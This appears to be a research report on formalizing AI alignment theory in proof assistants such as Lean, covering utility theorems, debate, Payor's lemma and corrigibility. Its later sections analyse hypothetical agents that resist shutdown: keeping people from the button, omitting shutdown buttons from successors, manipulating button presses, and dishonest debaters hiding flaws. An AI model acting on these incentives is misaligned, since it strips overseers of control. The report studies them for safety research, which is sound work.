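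A better AI tester finds failures sooner, but finding no failures still doesn't guarantee that a program is safe. A tester that tries a limited number of inputs on each program, and declares the program safe if none of them fails, must be wrong about infinitely many unsafe programs. If it were wrong about only finitely many, someone could correct it with a table of the exceptions, and the result would be a method that sorts every program correctly into safe and unsafe. A theorem that goes back to Alan Turing in 1936 rules out any such method.

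Turing's theorem is about methods that work for all programs, so it does not prevent anyone from proving that a particular program is safe. The usual way to do this is to find an invariant, a property that holds at the start and that every step of the program preserves. Suppose a program starts with a total of 0, repeatedly asks the user for a whole number, and adds twice that number to the total. Testing cannot show that the total will never be 7, because there are infinitely many sequences of inputs. But the total starts out even, and each step adds an even number to it. The sum of two even numbers is even, as the Lean example at the beginning of this report proves, so the total stays even and never reaches 7, whatever numbers the user enters and however many steps the program runs.

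Programmers have used proofs like this for real software, including the seL4 operating system kernel. Finding an invariant for a large program is much harder, and some safe programs have no safety proof in a given theory. But a designer can rebuild a program until its safety is provable, whereas a mathematician can't change the Riemann hypothesis to make it easier to prove. Kang and Kim recommend designing a system with its safety proof in mind, before deployment.

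The contrast between mathematics and security is weaker than Kang and Kim's title suggests. The Riemann hypothesis concerns every zero of the zeta function except the well-understood ones, so no list of checked zeros could have proved it. Alpöge supplied a witness for a different claim, that the hypothesis has a proof. A proof that a sandbox is secure would likewise be a witness for the claim that its security has a proof. The hypothesis and the sandbox's security are both claims about all cases, and a proof of either is something that somebody can find and a machine can check. Kang and Kim accept near the end of their paper that searching for a safety proof means searching for a witness.

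The remaining differences are mostly practical. Mathematicians don't call a conjecture a theorem just because many examples support it, but companies do rely on systems that have only passed tests. A failed search for a proof wastes only the money spent on it, while a failed search for a weakness may leave people relying on a system that an attacker can break. A security proof also needs a model that matches the deployed system, and attackers look for mismatches. AI that is good at finding proofs could therefore help with safety claims too, provided that people can state the claims precisely and the model of the system is accurate.

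### A safety theorem about nothing

A theorem can pass every mechanical check and still not apply to any system. In the Lean example below, `act a` is what an AI system does when someone tells it to do `a`.

```lean
theorem no_catastrophe (Action : Type) (act : Action → Action)
    (harmful : Action → Prop) (catastrophe : Prop)
    (obeys : ∀ a, act a = a)
    (refuses : ∀ a, harmful a → act a ≠ a)
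    (risk : ∃ a, harmful a) :
    ¬ catastrophe :=
  match risk with
  | ⟨a, ha⟩ => absurd (obeys a) (refuses a ha)
```

The theorem's three assumptions are that the system does whatever anyone tells it to do, that it refuses every harmful instruction, and that at least one possible action is harmful. The conclusion is that there will be no catastrophe (`¬` means "not"). A designer might want or expect each assumption to hold, but no system can satisfy all three, because it would have to both carry out and refuse the harmful instruction. The proof uses only this contradiction, and nothing in the theorem connects the word "catastrophe" to what the system does. If we delete the `¬`, the same proof shows that there will be a catastrophe.

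Logicians call a theorem like this vacuous. The code compiles, and the proof is valid and needs no extra axioms. Comparator would confirm that the code proves exactly this statement. Of the four criteria for the Riemann proof, the theorem fails only one, that the statement be right. The mistake is easy to see here, but in a long theory the conflicting assumptions might be spread across dozens of definitions that nobody has read together.

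Proof automation can help find such mistakes. A researcher can ask an AI prover to derive `False` from the assumptions alone. If it succeeds, the theorem is vacuous, but if it fails, the assumptions may still conflict. It is better to ask for a witness, a fully specified system with a proof that it meets every assumption. Even a very simple witness shows that the assumptions are compatible, though it may be very different from the systems the researcher cares about.

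## Which results in alignment theory can be machine-checked today?

Much of alignment theory is precise enough to write in Lean, but researchers have checked only a little of it with a proof assistant. The main work falls into four groups. The first contains results that proof assistants have already checked. The second contains results that are stated precisely but apparently not formalized. The third contains theories with precisely defined objects but open conjectures about them, and the fourth contains ideas that still have no precise statement. Autoformalization is now so fast that this sorting could soon be out of date.

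### The utility theorem

The oldest machine-checked result is the utility theorem, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. It is the usual justification for modelling an agent as maximizing a number. A lottery assigns a probability to each outcome in a finite set. The theorem assumes that an agent can compare any two lotteries and that its preferences are transitive, independent and continuous. Independence means that if the agent prefers p to q, mixing the same third lottery into both doesn't change that preference. Continuity rules out outcomes that are infinitely better than others. Under these assumptions, each outcome x has a utility u(x) such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The expected utility of a lottery p is the sum of p(x) × u(x) over all outcomes.

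The utility function u is constructed by assigning 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst. Suppose the best is a trip to Paris and the worst is a trip to a remote village. If the agent is indifferent between Rome and a lottery with a 70% chance of Paris and a 30% chance of the village, then Rome gets 0.7.

*Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem* (Parsert and Kaliszyk, 2018) proves the theorem in Isabelle, another proof assistant. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) presents a Lean 4 version and connects it to AI alignment. The Lean version's statement of continuity has a serious flaw.

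Li's axiom takes three lotteries, where p is at least as good as q, q is at least as good as r, and p is strictly better than r. It requires some mixture of p and r to be strictly better than q, and another to be strictly worse. This is reasonable when q lies strictly between p and r, but the axiom also applies when q is p itself. Some mixture of p and r must then be strictly better than p, although r is worse. Li proves from independence that no such mixture exists. So only an agent that is indifferent between all lotteries can satisfy the axioms as printed, and for this agent the theorem is trivial, because every outcome can have utility 0.

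The proof can still be valid, in which case the kernel will accept it. Looking for a witness that the axioms are compatible wouldn't have exposed the flaw either, because the indifferent agent is one. Trying to prove the converse, that every agent that maximizes expected utility satisfies the axioms, would have been better. An expected-utility maximizer that values an apple at 1 and an orange at 0 doesn't satisfy them, because no gamble between the two is better than an apple. Li reports checking that expected-utility maximizers satisfy all the axioms, but the code printed for this check covers only independence.

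Parsert and Kaliszyk did prove the converse. Parsert's Isabelle file, *Theory Neumann_Morgenstern_Utility_Theorem*, requires only that the agent finds some mixture of p and r exactly as good as q, and allows the mixture to be p or r itself. Its final theorem is an equivalence, so it covers exactly the agents that maximize expected utility. This proof is why the utility theorem belongs among the checked results. Li's version is easy to repair by applying the continuity axiom only when p is strictly better than q and q is strictly better than r.

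Li also claims that the Lean work provides a foundation for AI alignment "with mathematical guarantees", which the code does not support. It defines an AI with aligned preferences partly by a safety constraint. For any lottery with some chance of a catastrophe, there must be a lottery that the AI considers at least as good. But every lottery is at least as good as itself, so an AI that likes catastrophes best also satisfies the constraint. The proof in Lean takes one line, where `pref q p` means that q is at least as good as p:

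```lean
theorem safety_for_free {Lottery : Type} (pref : Lottery → Lottery → Prop)
    (complete : ∀ p q, pref p q ∨ pref q p) (p : Lottery) :
    ∃ q, pref q p :=
  ⟨p, (complete p p).elim id id⟩
```

Another condition should make the AI defer to people, but it seems to be backwards. If people prefer q to everything that they prefer p to, the AI must rank p at least as high as q. (This assumes that the code lists human preferences in the same order as the AI's.)

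Li's code also covers reward models, which learn a utility function from examples of human preferences. It declares as an axiom, without proof, that a reward model has complete and transitive preferences if it fits a consistent, non-empty dataset. This is false because the code lets a reward model have any preference relation, including one that contains only the single comparison in its dataset. That relation fits the data but isn't complete. Anyone who imports the axiom can therefore prove `False`. Listing the axioms behind a theorem, as Sutherland did for the Riemann proof, would show whether it depends on this one.

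Li presents the last part of the code as a way to compute an agent's utilities. A comment there gives sample results, such as 0.85 for Apple shares, but the function that should compute them returns 0 for every outcome.

### Debate

The second checked result concerns debate and is much closer to current alignment research. Debate is a proposal for supervising AI systems whose work is too long or difficult for people to check. Two AI models argue for opposite answers, and a person judges. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) asked how little the judge needs to see to reach the right verdict.

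Their simplest protocol treats a task as a computation with T steps. Some steps query an oracle, a black box that answers yes or no and represents human judgement. Debater A writes out every step, debater B points to one that it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step, so the number of oracle queries the judge makes does not grow with T. An honest B can find any mistake A makes, and no accusation will succeed if A makes none.

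People give different answers to the same question, so the main theorem allows a random oracle. At each step, A states the probability that a person would say yes, and a random draw decides which answer the computation uses. If B challenges the step, the judge puts the question to many people and rejects A's claim if the share who say yes is too far from the stated probability. For example, A might exclude a study from a review of evidence on caffeine and learning, and claim that three quarters of raters would find a clear flaw in the study.

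Small errors at many steps could add up to a wrong answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that changing the oracle's probabilities by at most δ changes the probability of the final answer by less than K × δ, for some fixed K. The number of human answers the judge needs then grows with K² and does not depend on T. The judge accepts with probability at least 3/5 if the right answer is yes and at most 2/5 if it is no, even when the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict widens this gap.

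The theorem describes how the required work grows, and the constants are enormous. When K is 1, the paper's protocol needs about 20 million human answers to settle one challenge. For a computation so sensitive that K grows as fast as T, the theorem guarantees no reduction in work.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues formalized this theorem in Lean 4, mainly to learn the language, they write. In the paper, the debaters generate random numbers together so that neither can control them, while the code takes the numbers from an outside source. The constants also differ, and the ones in the code are more reliable. To state the theorem, they used one type for random choices with finitely many outcomes and another for computations that query oracles, with separate oracles to count each participant's queries. They formalized only this result, so the paper's other theorems still rest on ordinary proofs.

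The kernel checks that the theorem holds for any oracle. The theorem's usefulness for a real model also depends on whether human judgement behaves like an oracle, whether an honest debater can predict human answers accurately, and whether the task has a chain of reasoning that people could verify if they had enough time. The kernel does not check these assumptions.

Later debate theory is just as precise, but nobody seems to have formalized it in a proof assistant. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that an honest debater may have a winning strategy without being able to learn it. In their model, the debaters don't know how the judge decides. In each round they propose an answer, exchange arguments and see the verdict, but not the right answer. In the one-exchange case, the right answer to x is the y for which the proposer has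 an argument that makes the judge conclude y whatever the responder replies. This definition would take only a few lines of Lean.

Lechner and colleagues found problems that opposed debaters cannot learn but cooperating debaters can learn with a fixed number of mistakes. They also proved that for any d greater than 1, there are problems on which the best learner makes d mistakes with a reliable judge, but at least on the order of d × k when the judge is wrong in k rounds. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the right answers, k wrong answers add only about k mistakes plus smaller terms.

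Brown-Cohen and colleagues needed two debaters because classical theorems about checking a single powerful prover fail when the computation can query a black-box oracle. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) still uses a single prover, with a verifier that runs in near-linear time and makes a sublinear number of oracle queries. The paper uses a 2015 protocol by Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, so a complete formalization would also have to cover that protocol.

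### Programs that cooperate on proof

Logicians have formalized self-reference several times. Russell O'Connor proved Gödel's first incompleteness theorem in Coq, and Lawrence Paulson proved both incompleteness theorems in Isabelle. Two other projects had direct links to MIRI's agenda. Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar built a limited form of self-trust in the proof assistant HOL4. It lets a user move from "this statement is provable" to the statement itself, but requires an assumption about very large infinite sets. Jason Gross, Jack Gallagher and Fallenstein formalized Löb's theorem in Agda and applied it to programs in the prisoner's dilemma.

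Löb's theorem is that if a system proves "if x is provable, then x", it also proves x. Suppose a program cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will, and it plays a copy of itself. A proof that the copy cooperates would make the program cooperate too. By Löb's theorem there is such a proof, so both cooperate. Bárász and colleagues' result builds on this argument.

James Payor found a lemma that can serve the same purpose and has a shorter proof. Andrew Critch presents it in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*. In the notation used here, □x means "x is provable". Payor's lemma is that if □(□x → x) → x is provable, then so is x. The proof uses ordinary logic, necessitation (if a is provable, so is □a) and distributivity (□(a → b) implies □a → □b).

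1. x → (□x → x) is provable, because if x is true, it is true whatever else holds.
2. □x → □(□x → x) follows from step 1 by necessitation and distributivity.
3. □(□x → x) → x is the assumption.
4. □x → x follows by chaining steps 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x) follows from step 4 by necessitation.
6. x follows from steps 3 and 5.

The same proof in Lean needs no library. Here `imp a b` stands for a → b, `box` for □, and `Prov` for "is provable".

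```lean
theorem payor {S : Type} (imp : S → S → S) (box : S → S) (Prov : S → Prop)
    (taut : ∀ a b, Prov (imp a (imp b a)))
    (mp : ∀ {a b}, Prov (imp a b) → Prov a → Prov b)
    (chain : ∀ {a b c}, Prov (imp a b) → Prov (imp b c) → Prov (imp a c))
    (nec : ∀ {a}, Prov a → Prov (box a))
    (dist : ∀ {a b}, Prov (imp (box (imp a b)) (imp (box a) (box b))))
    (x : S) (h : Prov (imp (box (imp (box x) x)) x)) : Prov x :=
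  have s1 := taut x (box x)
  have s2 := mp dist (nec s1)
  have s3 := h
  have s4 := chain s2 s3
  have s5 := nec s4
  mp s3 s5
```

This theorem assumes the rules of logic, so it holds for any notion of provability that obeys them. Applying it to a particular system, such as standard arithmetic, would also require proving that the system's own notion of provability obeys those rules. That proof takes far more work than proving the lemma, because it involves encoding proofs as numbers.

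Critch applies Payor's lemma to a group of three agents. Let E be the statement that all three cooperate, and let □E mean that each agent's own proof system proves E. Each agent cooperates if its system proves □E → E, so if all three systems prove this, E holds. Therefore □(□E → E) → E is provable, and by the lemma, so is E. This argument takes about 6 lines of logic, compared with about 18 for one that first proves Löb's theorem.

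*Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* interprets □x as "the group verifies that it will cooperate" and □x → x as "the group is trustworthy", in the sense that it cooperates if it verifies that it will. On this reading, if the members cooperate whenever the group verifies its own trustworthiness, they will cooperate. The kernel confirms the six steps but does not check this interpretation, which could fail in several ways.

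This theory allows proofs of any length, but a real program has to stop searching at some point. A real verifier may also have bugs, so an actual group may not cooperate even if it verifies that it will.

Safety from exploitation also depends on people trusting that the proof system doesn't prove falsehoods. One commenter on Critch's post considers an agent that cooperates exactly when it can prove □A → B, where A now stands for the statement that this agent cooperates and B for the statement that the other agent does. Using the extra rule that □a implies □□a, the commenter shows that if A is true, then B is provable. Concluding that B is true requires trust in the system, because the system can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true.

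The most interesting difficulty is that the agent should be asking what B would do if A cooperated, and logical implication is only a stand-in for that question. In logic, "if A cooperates, then B cooperates" is true whenever A defects. An agent that proved there was no argument for cooperation would therefore cooperate, which looks foolish. A defender of the approach replies in the comments that a consistent system can never prove this, because it cannot prove that any statement lacks a proof. The foolish case therefore never arises, but the defender admits that the construction may work "just because two different weirdnesses are canceling each other out".

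### Precise, but apparently not formalized

Logical induction is probably the most important theory in this group. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI developed it in 2016 to address the problem of logical uncertainty. They treat a reasoner's probabilities as market prices. A contract on a mathematical sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, and each day the reasoner sets a price for it. Traders can follow any strategy computable in polynomial time. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay bounded while its possible gains grow without limit. A logical inductor is a reasoner that no such trader can exploit.

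Suppose a reasoner keeps pricing sentences of the form "the nth digit of π is 7" at 50 cents as n grows, while only about a tenth of them are true. A trader who sells these contracts makes an average of about 40 cents on each, so the profits grow without limit. A logical inductor must therefore move its prices towards 10 cents before it has calculated the digits. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable logical inductor exists and derived many such properties from the definition.

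The definition and proofs in "Logical Induction" are ready to be formalized in a proof assistant. This would require a usable theory of polynomial-time computation, an encoding of arithmetic sentences, and a fixed-point theorem for setting the market prices that serve as the inductor's probabilities. A formalization would settle whether the proofs are correct, but not whether a logical inductor can be practical. The known construction is far too slow to run.

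AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealized agent, extends Solomonoff's learner from predictions to actions. It weights environments the same way and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. No program can compute AIXI, but Lean can easily express uncomputable definitions. A formalization still needs a universal machine, a measure of how long the shortest program for an environment is, and a version of probability in which the total may be less than 1, because some programs never finish. The theorems about when optimal agents seek power are also precise, and many need less machinery because they concern environments with finitely many states.

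The results on finite factored sets look like the easiest to machine-check. Garrabrant introduced these sets in 2021 as a way to infer which events come before others. A factorization of a finite set is a collection of ways to sort its elements, called factors, such that choosing one class from each factor picks out exactly one element. For two coin tosses, sorting by the first coin and by the second coin gives a factorization. The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines it. The first coin's history contains only the first coin, while the history of "the coins match" contains both. Since one history contains the other, the first coin comes before the match. The main theorem is that two variables have disjoint histories exactly when they are independent under every distribution in which the factors are independent. A similar result holds for conditional independence.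 Mathlib already has finite sets, partitions and a good deal of probability theory, so there seem to be very few obstacles to formalizing these results.

Mathlib is weaker on the theory of efficient computation, which debate and logical induction both rely on. A shared library of oracles, query counts and polynomial-time programs would probably help alignment theory more than formalizing any one theorem, because authors would no longer have to build these parts themselves.

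### Precise objects with open conjectures

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism for agents whose environment is too complicated for any of their hypotheses to describe fully. An ordinary hypothesis has to give a probability to everything the agent might observe, but an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can specify that every even-numbered bit will be 0 and leave the odd-numbered bits open. Formally, the hypothesis is a convex set of probability distributions, in this example all those in which the even-numbered bits are 0. The agent chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected utility across the distributions in the set.

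Kosoy and Appel proved that such agents can update on evidence without later regretting their earlier plans. Mathlib's convex sets and measures cover much of what the basic definitions need. The difficult questions are about learning, such as which classes of these hypotheses an agent can learn and how fast. Some of these questions require proving a bound, but for others researchers must first decide what kind of bound would be useful.

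John Wentworth and David Lorell's theory of natural latents describes when two minds with different models of the world must share a concept. Two large batches of rolls of the same biased die are independent given the bias, and either batch alone is enough to estimate the bias. A natural latent is a variable that, like the bias, has both properties.

The exact version of the central theorem has a very short proof. Let X and Y be the two batches, let L be any variable that makes them independent, and let N be a variable that X and Y each determine. Then L determines N. Once L is fixed, the value of N computed from X is independent of the value computed from Y. These are the same value, so N is independent of itself and can only have one value. Therefore, if two agents' latents are both natural, each agent can work out the other's latent from its own.

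An AI prover could probably formalize this today. But in practice a batch of rolls determines the bias only approximately, and the useful theorems are about how the errors grow. In 2025 Wentworth and Lorell asked whether the existence of an approximate natural latent always guarantees the existence of another that the data almost determine. This problem is excellent for an automated prover because the definitions are fixed and either a proof or a counterexample would help.

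Real agents are uncertain, so it is also an open question whether Payor's lemma still holds when probable belief replaces proof. Löb's theorem does not, and *Comparing Payor & Löb* adds that cooperation based on Löb's theorem is fragile, because it can depend on which of two proof systems an agent uses even when the agent is confident that both are sound. *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* proposes that Payor's lemma may hold for probable belief, but opens by asking readers to check the mathematics. In May 2026 the reference page *Payor's Lemma* still described a probabilistic version only as a possibility. In the comments on Critch's post, one participant gives a rough conjecture for programs with limited time to search for proofs. It refers to "short", "medium" and "long" proofs, and the participant has not yet worked out how long each may be.

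### Not yet stated precisely

Some questions need to be defined more precisely before anyone can try to prove an answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues end their paper by asking whether debate still works when the judge is wrong about some questions. They suggest several ways to make this precise, such as assuming that the judge is always wrong on a limited set of questions, or wrong on a random selection. Lechner and colleagues allowed arbitrary errors in at most k rounds, and could then prove their lower bound. Different assumptions about errors might lead to a much more encouraging answer.

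Obfuscated arguments are harder to define precisely. A dishonest debater can quickly produce a long argument with a hidden mistake that an honest debater would need exponential time to find. The doubly-efficient protocol avoids this by covering only tasks with a chain of reasoning that people could check in full. Brown-Cohen and colleagues wanted a model that covers more tasks and still gives the honest debater an efficient strategy. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) is a later attempt to address the problem.

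Decision theory has the same difficulty with counterfactuals. Researchers have not agreed on what should replace logical implication in a formal account of what B would do if A cooperated.

Most of the concepts people care about in alignment also belong here. There are partial formal results on corrigibility, deception, and what it means for a system to share human values, but none of these has an agreed definition that covers the whole idea.

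## Can proof automation find the right definitions?

Many alignment researchers think missing definitions of agency, optimization, corrigibility and human values hold their theory back more than missing proofs do. A prover works only on the statements someone gives it.

### Where the questions come from

Some mathematicians say much the same about their own subject. In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), the geometer William Thurston describes a popular picture in which mathematicians start from given structures and axioms, collect important questions about them, and look for proofs. He objects that this picture doesn't explain where the questions come from. He measures progress by how well people understand mathematics. When two mathematicians used a huge computation to prove that four colors are enough for any map, the result was controversial. Thurston thinks this was mainly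 because people wanted to understand why the theorem was true, rather than because they doubted the proof.

Thurston's main example is the derivative. One can think of it as the slope of a tangent, the speed at an instant, the best straight-line approximation to a curve, or what the curve looks like under a very powerful microscope. He says the differences between these ideas start to disappear once someone translates them into formal definitions. A formal definition therefore captures only part of what its author knew, and the part it leaves out might have suggested the next question.

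In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) calls Theorem 0.5 of one of his old preprints his second-best result, although its proof took only a few pages of fairly ordinary group theory. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding a framework in which it was easy to express. He later used one of the preprint's definitions to solve a classical problem in his field, so the definition turned out to be more valuable than the theorem. A current AI prover could perhaps have written the proof, but it would have needed the framework first. *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (2026) concludes more generally that proofs are unlikely to add much to our understanding without the right definitions.

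This testimony comes from unusually gifted people, and Thurston had a personal stake. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had criticized him for never fully publishing the proof of one of his great insights. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) notes that people who quote Thurston's essay often forget this. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* (1994), Jaffe and Quinn warned that a mathematician of his power should be very careful about extrapolating from his own experience to the needs of others. The AI results of autumn 2026 also count against a general rule, since several settled questions that experts had stated precisely long before but failed to answer.

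Alignment theory, by contrast, often lacks a precise question. In 2018 Nate Soares of MIRI called much of the institute's work "deconfusion", meaning learning to think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense by accident. John Wentworth asks for the "true names" of concepts, meaning definitions that still fit the concept when a powerful optimizer is looking for loopholes.

Suppose a program is given a secret number, which is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and we want to stop it from leaking the number. If we define a leak as a correlation between the secret and the program's output, the program can output the square of the secret. The correlation is then zero, but anyone who sees a 0 knows the secret is 0. Claude Shannon's mutual information is a better definition, because it is zero only when the output and the secret are independent. Correlation is good enough for many purposes,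 but it fails here because the program is trying to get around it. A capable AI system might do the same to a definition of deception or harm.

### The shutdown button

Corrigibility is a good test of the argument because researchers have written down requirements for it, proposed definitions and proved theorems about them. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, reduced the problem to an agent with a shutdown button. They looked for a utility function that would meet five requirements:

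1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to cause someone else to press it.
4. It builds successors and other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its ordinary goal.

A simple attempt gives the agent its ordinary utility if nobody presses the button and a fixed reward for shutting down if somebody does. Soares and colleagues proved that if the reward is too low, the agent will use resources to keep people away from the button. If the reward is too high, the agent will use resources to get the button pressed, and it might alarm people into pressing it.

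Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had proposed a way to avoid both incentives. He imagined an AI guarded by a person with a finger on a detonator. A very intelligent AI could take control of the detonator or the person, so Armstrong wanted to make the AI indifferent to the detonation. In the version that Soares and colleagues studied, the agent receives a correction whenever someone presses the button. If continuing is worth 10 to the agent and shutting down is worth 2, the correction is 8. This makes both outcomes worth 10, so the agent has no reason to interfere with the button.

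The correction depends on the agent's first action a:

f(a) = (expected ordinary utility after a, if nobody presses the button) − (expected shutdown utility after a, if somebody does)

Soares and colleagues proved that this agent shuts down when someone presses the button, and that it always prefers the action with the higher expected ordinary utility given that nobody presses it. This looks reassuring, because the agent won't give up any of that utility to change the chance of a press.

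Now suppose the agent is building a successor, and including a shutdown button would lower its utility by 0.1. With the button, continuing is worth 9.9, and the correction makes shutting down worth 9.9 as well. Without the button, continuing is worth 10. If someone tries to shut everything down, the successor will keep running, which might score −1,000 on the shutdown utility function. But the correction rises to 1,010, so this outcome is also worth 10. The agent therefore leaves the button out, however small the loss of utility from including it and however terrible the result of omitting it.

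The Lean version is very short. `keepRun` and `keepStop` are the values of continuing and shutting down, before the correction, when the successor has a button, and `dropRun` and `dropStop` are the corresponding values when it doesn't.

```lean
theorem drops_button (keepRun keepStop dropRun dropStop : Int)
    (cheaper : keepRun < dropRun) :
    keepStop + (keepRun - keepStop) < dropStop + (dropRun - dropStop) := by
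  omega
```

The `omega` command proves simple facts about whole numbers, so we can measure utility in tenths and compare 99 with 100. The proof is easy because the two shutdown values cancel. The same cancellation makes the agent indifferent to the button, so we can't remove the fault without changing the rest of the definition.

Soares and colleagues used a coin toss to show another failure. Suppose the agent gets utility 10 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, its expected utility is 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected utility given no press is 10, and the correction gives the agent 10 after tails too. The agent therefore builds the arm, which violates the third requirement.

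The arm doesn't contradict the theorem, because it raises the agent's expected utility given no press. The formal description of manipulation is at fault, because it covers only actions that sacrifice some of this utility to change the chance of a press. Soares and colleagues warned that the description can also cover innocent behavior. For example, an agent might put extra effort into making its successor safe, and programmers who see this might be less likely to press the button.

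So a proof assistant could accept every theorem in the paper, and utility indifference would still be a poor definition of corrigibility. Soares and colleagues trace the problem with successors to a tension between their fourth and fifth requirements. People have to decide how much of its ordinary goal an agent should give up to keep a successor under human control. An agent that won't give up any of it drops the shutdown button, but one that will give up whatever it takes might spend enormous resources repeatedly checking that people can still shut it down, so people have to choose something in between. They also have to decide what shutting down means, because an agent in the middle of a construction project could injure people nearby if it stopped all its machinery at once.

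### A proof of corrigibility

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) claims to satisfy all five requirements. It first shows that no single reward of the usual kind can meet them all across environments in which an agent can shut itself off, tamper with its own reward, or reach catastrophic states that its reward wrongly counts as good. Nayebi therefore gives the agent five separate scores, for deferring to a person, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. The weights on these scores decrease in that order.

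In the one-round version, an assistant can act immediately, which disables the switch, turn itself off, or wait for a person to approve the action or shut it down. Waiting scores +1 for deference, and the other two choices score −1. If the task is worth between −1 and 1, and any irreversible effect is penalized by a full point, the weights 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 meet Nayebi's conditions. Waiting scores at least 7 − 4 − 3 − 1 = −1, even if everything else goes badly. Acting scores at most −7 + 4 + 1 = −2, so the best policy is always to wait.

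The argument is correct, but it assumes most of what we wanted to prove. The agent waits because the designer has rewarded waiting more than everything that could compete with it. The designer's choice of weights also settles the question that Soares and colleagues left open, since the agent will give up any amount of task value to defer. That may be a good choice, but the theorem doesn't justify it.

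Nayebi also shows that if the agent learns its scores imperfectly and plans imperfectly, the probability that it fails to wait, lies, or does something irreversible is at most a constant times the total error. With the weights above, the constant is 7/3, so a total error of 0.03 means at most a 7% chance of failure.

The 2025 version contains a mistake in a definition. It counts the switch as working if the assistant ends up in an "off" state after waiting and being told to shut down, but it defines the "off" states to include every state that this sequence leads to. The switch therefore always counts as working, even if somebody has cut the wire, and the score for keeping it usable is always 0. Nayebi's February 2026 version fixes the definition by requiring the assistant to actually be off. The one-round theorem and its conditions on the weights are the same in both versions, because the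 proof never depended on what this score measured.

The theorem for many rounds needs stronger assumptions. Nayebi defines the action that creates successors so that they have the same five values. The fourth requirement, which utility indifference failed to meet, is therefore largely assumed.

The agent must also be extremely short-sighted. Let γ be the value it puts on a reward one round from now, relative to the same reward now. Each safety margin, the amount by which good conduct is sure to outscore bad conduct in one round, must be larger than 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M is the largest possible total score in a round. Nayebi notes that raising the weights can achieve this only when γ is small, and suggests a γ below 1/2 for the first margin. But the conditions together require γ to be below 1/9. The margin for avoiding irreversible effects is smaller than the weight on that score, and M is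 more than four times that weight because three of the other weights are larger, so 8γ/(1 − γ) must be less than 1.

An agent like this cares less than a ninth as much about the next round as about the current one, so it has little reason to resist shutdown in the first place. For more patient agents, Nayebi suggests limiting the size of the rewards.

The paper's guarantee that the agent will benefit people over many rounds is weaker still. It allows a positive amount of error only if the agent's task value, in the worst case without a safety failure, is greater than the maximum possible task value, which is impossible. If the two are equal, the permitted error is zero. The one-round guarantee doesn't have this problem, but it assumes that people shut the agent down whenever they should. Nayebi shows why this assumption matters with an example in which the agent's action is worth −2 and shutting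 down is worth −1. If the person always approves, a perfectly corrigible agent will take the harmful action.

### Is this the right problem?

Researchers also disagree about what the requirements should be. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) compares the broad idea of corrigibility with a shorter list by the philosopher Elliott Thornley and proposes another. Thornley's agent must shut down when someone presses the button, must neither prevent nor cause a press, and must otherwise pursue its goals competently. Thorstad drops the ban on causing shutdown. An agent that realizes its plan will lead to a catastrophe and asks people to switch it off would violate the third requirement of Soares and colleagues, but Thorstad sees no reason to forbid this. A prover can work out what follows from either list, but it can't determine which one to adopt.

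Thorstad also questions what we can learn about real danger from the existing theorems. Thornley proved from six assumptions that an agent will try to prevent people from pressing its shutdown button if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button isn't pressed. One assumption is that the agent cares only about the results, not about whether it has tampered with the button. Thorstad accepts the proof but thinks it leaves out what happens when people ask the agent to shut down. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it alone, but drops it when told to. An AI might likewise prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop. The request is evidence that something is wrong, and an agent that respects people's wishes would also care whether it had obeyed.

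A defender of Thornley can reply that people need a shutdown button most when the designers have failed to make the agent care about their wishes. Thorstad answers that an agent can fall well short of perfect obedience and still care enough to heed an urgent warning about a catastrophe. This dispute is about what training produces, so a better proof wouldn't settle it.

Thorstad makes a similar objection to a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár. They assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that leads to the best behavior in training. In some new situations, most of these functions favor avoiding shutdown. But the same assumption would imply that an AI that learned not to steal garden snakes has learned nothing about whether to steal an albino snake. Current models, Thorstad notes, generalize much better than this. The theorem follows from its assumptions,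 but the assumption about learning is implausible.

Definitions can also hide how much performance a safety proposal sacrifices. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents to have no preference about how long they keep running, and measured their "Usefulness" in a coin-collecting game. For each possible length of the game, the measure divides the coins collected by the most that any agent could collect in that time, and averages the results. Suppose a short game offers one coin, but an agent can press a button to get a longer game with 100. An agent that chooses each length half the time and collects every available coin gets the maximum Usefulness score. It collects 50.5 coins on average, while an agent that always extends the game can collect 100.

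Thorstad notes that this loss can be arbitrarily large, and that Cullen and colleagues know their measure differs from ordinary usefulness. The group could fairly respond that some loss is unavoidable, since they were trying to prevent an agent from always making sacrifices to keep running. But people need to see the loss to decide whether it is worth accepting, and they might miss it in a theorem about "Usefulness".

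### Testing definitions with proofs

People often discover what is wrong with a definition by proving things about it, which seriously weakens the case that definitions are the bottleneck. For example, few people would see immediately from the formula for the correction that the agent will leave the button out of its successor, and Soares and colleagues had to derive this. If each derivation takes minutes instead of weeks, researchers can test many more definitions.

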